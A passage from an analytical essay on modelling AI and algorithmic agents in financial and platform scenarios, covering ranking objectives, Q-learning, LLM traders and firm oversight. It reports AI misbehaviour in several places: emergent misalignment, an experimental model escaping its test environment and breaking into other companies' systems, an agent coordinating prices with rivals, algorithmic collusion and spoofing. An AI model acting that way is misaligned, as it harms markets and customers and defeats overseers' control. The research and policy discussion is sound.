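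Some readers of the code concluded that one report would cancel out 468 likes. The next day, X's developers added a note explaining that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. The average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like, so reports would barely affect the ranking without a large weight. With that weight, even a small probability can change the order. If post A also had a 0.001 chance of a report, its score would fall by 0.234 to 0.136, below post B's.

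JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments that follow the sum, so the sum alone doesn't determine the order of posts. One cuts the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that the third keeps 43.75% of its score. If post A were its author's third, its score would fall from 0.37 to 0.16, and post B would go first. Another adjustment multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. A scenario in which X simply maximises the weighted sum would put posts in the wrong order in such cases. The modeller could count the adjustments as part of the objective, but with enough such additions, any list of rules could be called an objective, and the description would lose the compactness that made it attractive.

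The August release still leaves out the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks X's rules, because X wants to make evasion harder, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Antipov notes that some settings differ between groups of users in experiments. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code, a general limit of code releases that Bekavac and Mayer stress. In October, Elon Musk announced a model to predict viewing time more accurately and another to find posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reports that X had not disclosed how much influence these models would have compared with the existing signals. A modeller can now write down most of X's ranking objective, but should date the description because the objective can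 change.

### Planning over many sessions

X's published formula scores one post for one viewer on one request. A recommender can also account for how a post affects later visits. An early example was FeedRec, which Zou, Song and colleagues developed with researchers at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, and described in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019). Like X's score, its reward at each step is a weighted sum, but it combines observed clicks, whether the user scrolls on, and how soon the user returns. The return term is a constant divided by the time between visits, so it is four times as large when the user returns after one day as when they return after four.

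FeedRec ranks an item by its expected total reward:

value = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after that + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a return visit is worth 5. Post A earns 0.80 now and leaves the user with a 50% chance of returning, so its value is 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 3.05. Post B earns 0.60 now but leaves a 60% chance of returning, so its value is 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 5 = 3.30. Post B therefore ranks first, although Post A would rank first if only the current visit counted.

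Nobody can calculate these values directly for every user and item, so FeedRec estimates them with a neural network. It uses a form of Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. Because an untrained system's experiments would annoy real users, Zou and colleagues trained FeedRec using past records and a second network that simulated users' responses. FeedRec outperformed the leading methods of the time on artificial data and on data from an online shop.

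In a scenario, an algorithm's planning horizon matters as much as the weights in its objective. A recommender that plans beyond a single visit may show a post that looks like a mistake when judged on that visit alone. Its objective also rewards anything that brings users back, whether or not they are glad they visited.

### Inferring the objective from behaviour

Most firms don't publish their objectives, so researchers try to infer them from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour the best choice, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best behaviour under a given reward. The researcher first lists the possible situations and actions, and how each action changes the situation. Each observed choice then supplies an inequality, because the action taken must be worth at least as much as every alternative. Any reward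 that satisfies all the inequalities is a candidate.

In *Behavior Based Learning in Identifying High Frequency Trading Strategies*, Yang, Paddrik and colleagues (2012) used this method to infer a reward function for each trader in a simulated market for E-mini S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on the future level of an index of large American companies. They then sorted the traders by their inferred rewards and distinguished high-frequency traders from others with more than 90% accuracy. This result is useful to a regulator who wants to know what kinds of trader are in a market. But sorting requires only that the inferred rewards differ between types of trader, so it could work even if none of those rewards correctly described what the traders pursue.

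An objective inferred from behaviour could easily be wrong, because many objectives fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell pointed out that a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, so researchers need another rule to choose among the candidates. In the feed example, an observer who saw post A above post B would learn only that a reply counts for more than five clicks. More observations narrow the range, but perhaps not by much. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranker with predictions for replies, reposts, likes and quotes, and ran it on posts about the 2024 US election. When they replaced the 2023 weights with those of August 2026, which cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5, the order barely changed. The rank correlation was 0.995, where 1 means an identical order. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, 1,489 gave a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original order. A modeller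 who needs only the order of posts can therefore use roughly correct weights, at least for posts like these, but would learn little about the true weights from the order alone.

In the execution program, this ambiguity can make a policy test misleading. The schedule depends on λσ²/η, so an observer can infer the ratio of the risk weight to the estimated price impact, but neither number separately. A bold firm that assumes its sales barely move the price will follow the same schedule as a nervous firm with four times the risk weight and four times the impact estimate. Both sell 87% of their shares by halfway. If a regulator then introduces a charge for moving the price that adds three times the bold firm's estimate to η for both firms, the bold firm's η rises from 1 to 4 and the nervous firm's from 4 to 7. The bold firm now sells 68% by halfway and the nervous firm 79%. This difference could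 not have been predicted from data collected before the charge, unless volatility or market depth had changed in a way that distinguished the two firms.

The method also assumes that the behaviour is close to optimal. A firm that sells early might be averse to risk, or it might be making a mistake. If the researcher allows for mistakes, even more objectives will fit the firm's behaviour.

### When the learned behaviour departs from the objective

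The execution program and X's ranker calculate with an explicit formula when they act. A modeller who has the formula, the system's estimates and any rules applied afterwards can work out what the system will do. A trained system may be different, because the objective shapes it during training and need not appear in what it does later.

Training can fail. Zou and colleagues warn that learning can become unstable when it combines neural networks, estimates built on other estimates, and old records. They added the simulated users partly to prevent this. A recommender whose training failed in this way would behave quite differently from what its stated objective implies.

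Success in training can also give a false idea of what a program optimises. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play the video game CoinRun by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had predicted the same behaviour throughout training, and predicted different behaviour only in new conditions, where knowing the objective was supposed to be most useful.

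*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more troubling case. Some language models trained to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws also gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. Models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, did not show this effect. Nobody could have predicted the hostile answers from the training objective, which rewarded only reproducing the code.

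The view therefore works best for systems that calculate their objective each time they act. For a trained system, the objective is a reasonable first guess that the modeller should test in conditions that differ from training. The LLM agents in Project Logos need particular care because an instruction to maximise returns is part of the model's input, not the objective it was trained on. Adding public policy aims to agents' objectives, as Breeden suggests, would have a calculable effect on an execution program, just as the charge for moving the price did. With an LLM agent, researchers would have to run the simulation to find out whether the new aims changed anything.

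## The view that the learning method itself has to be in the model

If training can leave a system doing something its objective does not imply, a modeller may need to run the trained system inside the scenario. Some economists now do this by replacing the imaginary investors in a standard economic model with real learning algorithms or language models, while keeping the objective the same. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a mutual fund. Algorithms that learned by trial and error rushed to take their money out of a healthy fund, while LLM agents left theirs in, even though both had the goal of earning the highest return.

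Two programs with the same objective can behave differently because they learn differently. A scenario that described both only as maximising returns would predict the same behaviour from each and be wrong about at least one. An objective ranks outcomes, but a learning program has to work out from its own experience which actions lead to which outcomes, and that experience can mislead it. In some situations, several outcomes are also consistent with everyone maximising, so which one occurs depends on something else about the system.

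### One step of Q-learning

The trial-and-error investors used Q-learning, the method that FeedRec adapted to rank products. In its basic form, the program keeps its reward estimates in a table and revises one entry after every action:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the latest experience, and γ is the discount factor on later rewards. Most of the time the program takes the action with the highest estimate. Occasionally it explores by picking an action at random. Programmers usually make exploration rarer as training goes on.

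Suppose an investor can withdraw £1 now or stay in a fund that pays £2 with a probability of 80% and otherwise pays nothing. Each decision stands alone, so the γ term drops out. Staying is worth £1.60 on average, and we assume the table already contains this value. With α at 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.9 × 1.60 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.44 if the fund fails and rises to 0.9 × 1.60 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.64 if it pays. The program keeps only this running estimate and never learns that the probability is 80%.

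### The redemption game

The full paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues' *Ex Machina*, which the European Central Bank published in May 2026, describes a fund with 50 investors who hold one share each. Twenty always stay. The other 30 choose between redeeming their share for 1 now and waiting for the fund's investments to mature. The strength of the economy, θ, lies between 0 and 1, and a share in an undisturbed fund eventually pays 2θ. To pay 1 to somebody who leaves early, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells at a discount, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, staying pays

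2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.9 if 25 do. So an investor should stay only if fewer than 20 others redeem.

Below θ = 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do. Above about 0.76 (rounded up to 0.77 in the paper), staying is best even if all 29 others leave. In between, "everyone stays" and "everyone redeems" are both equilibria, meaning that nobody could gain by switching alone, and theory does not determine which will occur.

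Anand and colleagues then added default risk in one treatment, so that the fund pays 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff is still 2θ, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave as before. In another treatment, they hid θ and gave each investor a private signal close to it. Theory then predicts that investors will redeem when their signal is below a single threshold, about 0.57 with these numbers. They also varied the cost of selling assets early.

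The Q-learning investors trained for 500,000 episodes in each of 25 runs. The LLM investors were 30 separate calls to DeepSeek's R1-0528 model, with the rules of the game in the prompt. When only one investor could act, both kinds correctly switched from redeeming to staying at around θ = 0.5, but with 30 investors their behavior diverged.

| Treatment | Theory | Q-learning investors | LLM investors |
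|---|---|---|---|
| θ known, no default risk | All redeem below 0.5, all stay above 0.77, either in between | All switch together at 0.56 | As theory predicts at the extremes, divided in between |
| θ known, default risk | No change | Redeem too often, up to about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Signals within 0.05 of θ, no default risk | Switch around 0.57 | Redeem somewhat too often | Close to theory |

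At 0.56, staying and redeeming pay equally if every other investor chooses between them at random with equal probability. This is probably not a coincidence, since the other investors did act at random early in training.

A policy's effect also depends on which kind of investor the model uses. Among LLM investors, unjustified redemptions rose steadily as assets became costlier to sell, roughly in line with theory. When Q-learning investors faced default risk and received precise signals, nearly all of them redeemed regardless of the cost of selling. A rule requiring funds to hold assets that are less costly to sell would therefore reduce unjustified redemptions among the LLM investors but have little effect on these Q-learning investors.

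### Why rare losses drive Q-learners out

The update rule is not biased against staying. In the example above, a success raises the estimate by 0.04 and happens 80% of the time, and a failure lowers it by 0.16 and happens 20% of the time, so the changes cancel out on average. But five failures in a row take the estimate from 1.60 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The investor then redeems and gets no information about what staying would have paid, so the estimate stays low. After a lucky run, the investor stays, and later results bring the estimate back down.

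Five straight failures have a probability of about one in 3,000, so they are not rare over 500,000 episodes. The investor can then return only by exploring, which it does less than 1% of the time by the end of training. Each investor that leaves also lowers the payoff to those that remain. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, a name earlier researchers took from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either.

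A test of this explanation reduced the loss from failure. A failed fund paid 0.75 instead of nothing, and a successful one paid less, so that the average return stayed the same. Investors then switched to staying at a θ about 0.2 lower and no longer redeemed where staying was clearly best. This is good evidence that the size of the occasional loss, rather than the average return, drives the effect.

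The learning rate affected the timing. At θ = 0.8, investors at every learning rate first learned to stay, and then the faster learners gradually went back to redeeming. The slowest were still staying when the simulation ended. A modeller who stopped the training early would have reported a stable fund. Anand and colleagues accept that constant exploration would correct the estimates, but consider it unrealistic because exploring costs money. That may be so, but a firm would presumably notice if its program kept abandoning healthy funds, and would retrain it. The simulation had no one who could do this.

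### Why identical LLM agents disagree

Default risk hardly affected the LLM investors because they worked out expected values from the prompt and had no history of losses. Their reasoning text usually gave the correct break-even point, such as 20 redemptions at θ = 0.6. The investors disagreed about what the others would do.

At θ = 0.55, with identical prompts, some agents reasoned that everyone would stay because that outcome pays the most, and they stayed. Others reasoned that everyone would play safe, or gave each choice an even chance, or prepared for the worst, and they redeemed. Each line of reasoning is defensible, and nothing in the prompt favored one. Anand and colleagues had set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero, but tiny numerical differences between calls still led to different reasoning.

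The agents reasoned more alike when each had only a private signal, even though they knew less. In that case, it is natural to assume that other investors will redeem if their signals fall below some cut-off, and at θ = 0.55 every agent reasoned this way. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, but this time they split because their signals differed.

These "beliefs" may not reflect how the first model reached its answer, because a second language model extracted them from the reasoning text, which may itself be an unfaithful record. Fewer agents chose the equivalent of redeeming when the prompt dropped the story about a fund and offered only "Action A" and "Action B", so a modeller who runs LLM investors has to treat the prompt as part of the decision procedure. Calling the model once and multiplying the answer by 30 would also be a mistake, because it would make a divided market look unanimous.

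### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Economists had been putting learning programs into their models for some time before this, mostly to study pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market with a few sellers. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. They kept prices up by punishing a price cut with a period of low prices, after which they gradually returned to high ones.

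The threat of a price war can make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two sellers each earn 10 a period at a high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns 16 once, then 4 in each of three periods of price war, for a total of 28 over four periods instead of 40. "Maximise profit" is therefore consistent with both high and low prices. Which emerges depends on what the programs remember and how they learn, and can even depend on the list of prices they may choose from. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, a study of sellers who take turns to set prices, reports stable collusion when the list was short. With a longer list, prices increasingly moved in cycles that were still above the competitive level.

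Q-learning needs long training, during which a rival may be able to exploit the program. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that these drawbacks led Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, to ask whether language models, which are already trained, would also collude. In their experiments, each firm used a separate LLM agent to set its prices. The agents set prices above the competitive level, although their instructions did not suggest retaliating against a cheaper rival or avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues also developed a method for analysing the agents' reasoning and found evidence that concern about price wars contributed to their reluctance to cut prices.

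LLM agents can also communicate, unlike the Q-learning programs in these studies. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulated double auctions in which sellers colluded more when they could message one another, to a degree that varied by model. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported a more explicit case from Vending-Bench, its test in which AI agents run a simulated vending business. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". This is much closer to an ordinary cartel than anything Calvano and colleagues observed.

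### Traders who hold back

Speculators in a financial market collude by trading less on what they know. For example, two speculators might both know that an asset is worth 12 more than its price, with each unit they buy raising the price by 1. If each maximizes its own profit, each buys 4 units, the price rises by 8, and each earns 4 × 4 = 16. If both held back and bought 3, the price would rise by 6 and each would earn 3 × 6 = 18, though either could then earn more by secretly buying more. Holding back also leaves the price further from the asset's true value, which harms everyone who relies on the price.

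Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning speculators into a more elaborate market of this kind. It also has a market maker who sets the price, investors who ignore short-term news, and noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. The speculators observed only the previous price and the asset's previous and current value. They learned to hold back their trading without communicating, and Dou and colleagues found two separate mechanisms behind this.

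When there is little noise trading and many investors ignore the news, the last price shows whether somebody has traded too aggressively. The programs then learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one, which resembles the punishment in the pricing experiments. When there is a lot of noise trading, prices don't show this, and aggressive trades have more erratic results. After a few heavy losses, a program drops them and seldom tries them again. This is the hot stove effect again, but here the excessive caution raises all the speculators' profits, while in the fund it lowered every investor's return. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

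Less noise trading strengthens collusion that relies on punishment but weakens collusion that comes from bad luck in learning. In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues reported that the speculators profited mainly from inattentive investors in the first case and from noise traders in the second. A scenario author who knew only that the speculators sought profit could not say who would lose, or whether less noise trading would strengthen or weaken the collusion.

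The same team has since studied speculators that can plan. Ordinary Q-learning reacts to past results, whereas a planning program also predicts how a trade today will affect later prices. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a market with many momentum traders, who buy because the price has been rising. After good news, the planning speculators bought together, pushed the price above the asset's value, and then sold to the traders who had followed them. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, notes that reactive Q-learners did not amplify price moves in this way. Both kinds of program trade for profit, so the change from a sluggish price to a bubble came from the learning method. This is probably the best evidence for the view, although the result depends on there being many momentum traders.

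### The objection that the learners are merely bad at learning

Some of the criticism concerns the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in Dou and colleagues' paper and asked how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement. This is a fair legal question, but a scenario modeller needs the resulting price, whatever the behaviour behind it is called.

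A more serious criticism comes from *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022). The version published in *Management Science* in June 2026 argues that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only over periods too long to matter to a firm. The experiments also commit the competitors to using the same algorithm. In a related argument, Abada and Lambin (2023) traced some outcomes that look collusive to poor exploration. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes how this could happen when programs are slow to learn the value of a competitive action and so all rate high prices as better at the same time.

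The first point matters more in markets where decisions are less frequent. At one decision a day, the 500,000 episodes in the redemption game would take almost 1,400 years, but at one a second they would take under six days. The objection is therefore strong for a shop that changes its prices each morning and weaker for a fast trading program. Even for the trading program, the market and the rival programs would have to stay much the same throughout.

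In the earlier draft, Dou and colleagues acknowledged that using identical algorithms helps collusion, though they consider it unnecessary, and pointed out that firms often build on similar models. They also argued that no speculator would adopt a better algorithm, because the others would follow and everyone's profits would disappear. This assumes that speculators would forgo the profits they could make by upgrading before the others caught up. Goldstein defends the experiments by arguing that an algorithm cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market, so its behaviour should carry over. That may be true of the algorithm, but the researchers still invented the simulated market around it.

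Dou and colleagues partly agree with the critics. "Artificial stupidity" is a case of poor exploration, and Dou and colleagues say it might not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition. Q-learners can learn to punish price cuts in a stable simulated market, given enough time and similar rivals. They can also end up with high prices because they have explored too little, and customers pay those prices for as long as the mistake lasts. Neither result shows that the pricing programs now in use collude. The objection about training time does not apply to the LLM pricing results, since the agents did not have to learn in the market, but those results depend on the model and the prompt.

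To tell the two kinds of high price apart, a modeller can force one seller to cut its price, watch whether the others retaliate, and then repeat the training with more exploration. If the high price disappears with better exploration, a firm could remove it by improving its software. A model with random traders would show neither problem, because random traders do not learn. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* similarly argues that market rules that work well with random traders may fail when the traders' errors are correlated.

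### Two studies of LLM traders

Language models have no table of estimates to inspect, so researchers have mostly studied them as psychologists study people. Two recent studies seem to disagree. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, concluded that LLM traders follow the crowd less than professionals do. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found that LLM traders have familiar human biases and produce bubbles.

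Hansen and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System, used LLM agents to repeat a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals. Participants trade an asset that is worth 0 or 100 if there is news about it and 50 if there is not. Each sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. When everyone knew there was news, the LLM agents bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. When the market maker could not be sure there was news, the figures were 97% and 51%. The LLM agents never herded (followed earlier trades against their own signal) in either version, but the professionals did so in only about 5% of decisions in the first version and 6% in the second, so the difference was small.

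Never herding was also a mistake. A market maker who doubts that there is any news raises the price too slowly after a series of purchases, which can make it profitable for other traders to buy too. In one session the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Given those trades, even a trader with a bad signal should have valued the asset at 83 and bought it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the signal, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on making optimal decisions, profitable herding rose from zero to 47% of decisions. The low rate of herding was therefore partly a result of the prompt, as was the apparent rationality. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the signals fell from 99% to 51%.

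Ouyang and Sui gave their agents no private signals. Twenty copies of one model traded a share over 20 rounds. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 a round and cash earned 5%, so the share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout. Across 14 models, the agents tended to sell shares that had risen in price and keep those that had fallen, and they expected recent price rises to continue. On average, prices climbed above the share's value of 14 and then fell back.

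These findings are compatible because an agent can ignore other people's trades when it has its own signal and still extrapolate from past prices when it has none. The models may have relied in each experiment on whatever the prompt made most prominent, though neither study tested this. Rationality in one task is a poor guide to rationality in another. In Hansen and Lee's study, Meta's Llama 3 70B followed its signals in at least 98% of decisions, the best record of the four models when news was certain. Its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, produced some of the worst bubbles in Ouyang and Sui's study, with a typical pricing error of almost 11 on a share worth 14.

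### How long a result lasts

The next version, Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released less than five months later, priced the same share to within about 0.2. Google's Gemini shows a similar gap, with a typical error of 7 for 2.0 Flash and 0.5 for 2.5 Flash Lite. A regulator's plan for bubbles based on the older versions would have been out of date within months, and newer models have since replaced all of these.

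Averaging across models doesn't solve the problem. Hansen and Lee's 61% is the average of four models' scores (98%, 71%, 38% and 37%), so it describes none of them, and two of the models did worse than the professionals. Across versions of the experiment, the range was 56% to 92% in their July 2025 draft, which used three models, and 61% to 97% in the later draft, which added Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Findings about Q-learning stay valid for longer. The update rule is a fixed formula, so a program that uses it and explores too little will still be prone to the hot stove effect in ten years. The assumption that firms use such programs can go out of date, however. With LLM agents, the experiment remains useful, including its benchmark for what a rational investor would do. Researchers can rerun it cheaply on each new model, with several wordings of the prompt, and use old results mainly to choose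 what to test. If Project Logos finds that its LLM agents herd, somebody will have to repeat the comparison whenever the models change.

A single firm's upgrade could also change the whole market. When Ouyang and Sui mixed two models in one market, the steadier model sometimes dampened the bubble, but in other pairings prices were as far from 14 as they had been with the less steady model alone. Anyone writing a scenario would therefore need to know which systems firms use and in what proportions. Regulators don't yet collect this information systematically. Anand and colleagues want firms to tell regulators what type of AI they use and how they train it, because otherwise stress tests will miss the differences that their experiment found.

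## The view that the firm, not the program, is the actor

Firms choose which AI to use and how to train it. Once a program is trading, they change its settings, cut the money it can trade with, overrule it, and sometimes switch it off. Many sociologists of finance, lawyers and supervisors therefore treat the firm as the actor and the program as the firm's tool. If they are right, a scenario that models only the code leaves out the decisions that matter most in a crisis, such as whether to stop trading and when to resume.

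Several US banks made decisions of this kind after an experimental OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face. Reuters' *米大手銀行、AIエージェントの暴走防止で管理強化 OpenAI事案を受け* reports that the banks set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. The banks also limited how long their agents could keep working, gave them fewer login credentials and restricted the systems they could reach. A scenario built from the agents' code and objectives would not have included these changes, because the cause was an accident at another company.

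### What interviews with traders add

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, has spent years interviewing the people who build and run high-speed trading programs. *How Algorithms Interact* (2019) and the book *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021) draw on these interviews. Exchanges usually fill the earliest orders at a given price first, so programs compete to join the queue early. Market-making programs, which post both bids and asks, try to cancel their quotes when the market moves, while other programs try to trade against those quotes before they disappear. For US shares, one of the main signals is the price of index futures traded in Chicago, which tends to move slightly before share prices do.

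The interviews also explain why firms build the programs as they do, which is a reason to model the firm even though all this happens too quickly for anyone to take part. Firms paid for ever faster links between Chicago and the share-trading data centres in New Jersey because a program that received the futures price late would lose money. A modeller with only the code would see a rule that reads the futures price, but would not see that a rival's new link could make the rule unprofitable and that the firm would then probably rewrite or drop it. Interviews are less useful for reconstructing what the programs did in a particular minute, since the people who built them were not making those decisions and may not want to reveal a strategy that still makes money.

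MacKenzie also discusses spoofing, in which a trader tries to mislead others about supply or demand by posting orders it plans to cancel. US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel. A program that learned by trial and error to post and cancel orders could mislead the market in the same way, even if no one at the firm intended it to.

### Who answers for the program

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address the general form of this problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). If liability depends on intention and AI systems have none, a firm could avoid liability by replacing an employee with an AI system. Ayres and Balkin want the law to hold the people and companies that design and deploy these systems to objective standards instead, such as reasonable care to reduce a risk. They argue that replacing an employee with a program should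 not lower the firm's duty of care. Their main examples are defamation and copyright. In the spoofing case, a court that followed their approach could ask what a reasonable firm would have done to stop its program from learning to spoof.

Financial supervisors already work in roughly this way. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) imagined two trading programs based on deep neural networks. "Val" estimates what assets are worth, and "Flo" predicts what other traders will do. Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits and so make a shock worse. Hall, who was giving personal views about possible future systems, argued that managers would be responsible for what either program did. They could not excuse themselves by saying that a model had departed from the simplified explanation they had been given, because they had accepted responsibility for that difference when they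 chose a complex model over a simple one.

Hall wanted such programs to have internal stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch. Managers would also have to train them to follow the regulator's rule book and repeat that training, because a neural network can forget earlier training when it learns something new. The managers' tests would need to distinguish a program that follows the rules from one that only avoids getting caught.

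Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in "Principals and Agents" (listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches*), a talk at a workshop on quantitative finance. In economics, a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out. Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of bids and asks that other traders rely on, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Hall had raised most of these dangers in 2024. In October 2025, Hall told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reported that if the Bank did find a problem, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators.

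The FCA takes a similar view. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice, and The Legal 500 reports that the FCA expects senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems. European rules on algorithmic trading also place their duties on firms.

Responsibility of this kind can change which programs reach the market. Hall understood in 2024 that firms were using deep learning to discover trading signals and putting those signals into simpler, more predictable programs. Hall attributed this caution to the risk of performing poorly or breaking the rules. A modeller who put Val straight into the 2024 market would have simulated a trader that firms were choosing not to deploy. Some of that caution remained in November 2026, when human traders still thought agentic traders were a long way off, partly because an agent might go rogue (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders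 ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*).

### Where the legal argument runs out

A firm can be responsible for an action that its program determines. A haulage company is liable if its lorry has bad brakes, but anyone who wants to know the stopping distance has to study the lorry. Similarly, Ayres and Balkin's argument covers who should pay for a crash and gives firms a reason to prevent one, but a modeller can't use it to predict how much a program will sell when prices fall by 5%.

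A firm may not be able to predict how its AI agent will act. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that delegating to an AI agent differs from the ordinary principal-agent problem. An employer who hires a human trader may lack information that the trader has, but could understand it if the trader explained it. With AI, Brunnermeier expects "asymmetric understanding", in which people cannot interpret the agent's decision rule using any concepts they have. They would then be unable to specify its objectives fully or check them from outside, and might not notice if it pursued the wrong ones.

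Brunnermeier describes a possible future, and today's agents may be easier to understand. The argument still weakens the case for modelling only the firm, because a manager who doesn't understand a program cannot be assumed to control it. Hall's position still holds, because a manager can be held liable for a program that nobody understands. That manager would have good reason to set tight limits on the program or not use it.

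The firm's control can also become a formality. Travers Smith's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses the Mills Review, commissioned by the FCA, of how AI could change financial services by 2030. The review found existing governance rules broadly adequate where a person remains the operator, collaborator or decision-maker, but found the problem harder where people merely approve what an AI system has decided. If a manager approves 99% of an agent's proposals within seconds, a model that attributes every decision to the manager will misrepresent what drives those decisions.

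### A test that some programs pass

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. To test whether a system is an agent, a researcher changes the effects of its actions, gives it a chance to adapt, and checks whether its decision procedure has changed.

Kenton and colleagues express this in a causal graph with two layers. The first contains events, such as an order and the price that follows. The second contains the mechanisms that produce those events, here the trader's rule for choosing orders and the market's rule for turning orders into prices. If changing the market's rule changes the trader's rule, that is evidence of an agent. A change in the trader's orders alone is not enough, because even a fixed formula gives different answers when its inputs differ.

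The portfolio insurer's program fails the test on its own but passes when considered together with the fund's manager. Suppose the market becomes so thin that each sale lowers the price twice as far as before. The fund will sell more, but its formula, including the multiplier k, will stay the same. The manager, however, might notice the damage and reduce k.

Whether a recommender is a fixed rule or an agent depends on how long the scenario lasts. Suppose users start to leave the platform after watching a kind of video that used to keep them there. A recommender with fixed weights will keep scoring those videos as before, but one that engineers retrain every night on what users did will soon score them lower. The retrained recommender is therefore a fixed rule in a scenario that lasts an hour and an agent in one that lasts a month. Even over a month, it adapts only to effects that reach its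 training data. If the videos made users sleep less without changing what they clicked on or how often they came back, the lost sleep would not affect the scores.

An LLM trader can pass the test if it can detect that the effects of its actions have changed. Anand and colleagues' LLM investors could respond to costlier asset sales because the prompt described the game. If the cost had risen while the prompt stayed the same, they could not have detected the change, because they had no earlier rounds to learn from. A researcher who applies the test to an LLM trader therefore has to state what information the trader is given and what it can remember.

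The test therefore gives no general reason to treat the firm, rather than the program, as the actor. Both can adapt, though usually at different speeds, and an adaptable firm may own a program that cannot adapt.

### A program inside a firm

The practical compromise is to model both the program and the firm as decision-makers. The program acts on its own rule, and the firm can override it after a delay. The modeller has to decide what the firm monitors, what would make it intervene, how long that takes, and when it would let the program restart. The firm also needs its own objective, since a program might be built only to make money while its owners also want to avoid bankruptcy and fines.

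The delay includes the time it takes to notice a problem, work out what is happening, and act. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reported that Breeden asked in June whether firms could "observe and contain" what their agents do. Hall pointed out that a tiny change in prices might flip a neural network's signal from "buy" to "strong sell", and that a person would find it extremely hard to tell whether this was an error or a response to real information.

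Suppose a program has £1 billion of shares and can sell every 10 milliseconds. It starts by selling £2 million, which lowers the price and triggers another sale. In a deep market, with plenty of bids, each sale is 10% smaller than the last. In a thin market each is 10% larger. After n rounds, total sales in millions of pounds are

20 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) in the deep market

20 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) in the thin market, until the shares run out

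| What stops the program | Delay | Rounds of selling | Sold in the deep market | Sold in the thin market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast automatic switch | 0.1 seconds | 10 | £13 million | £32 million |
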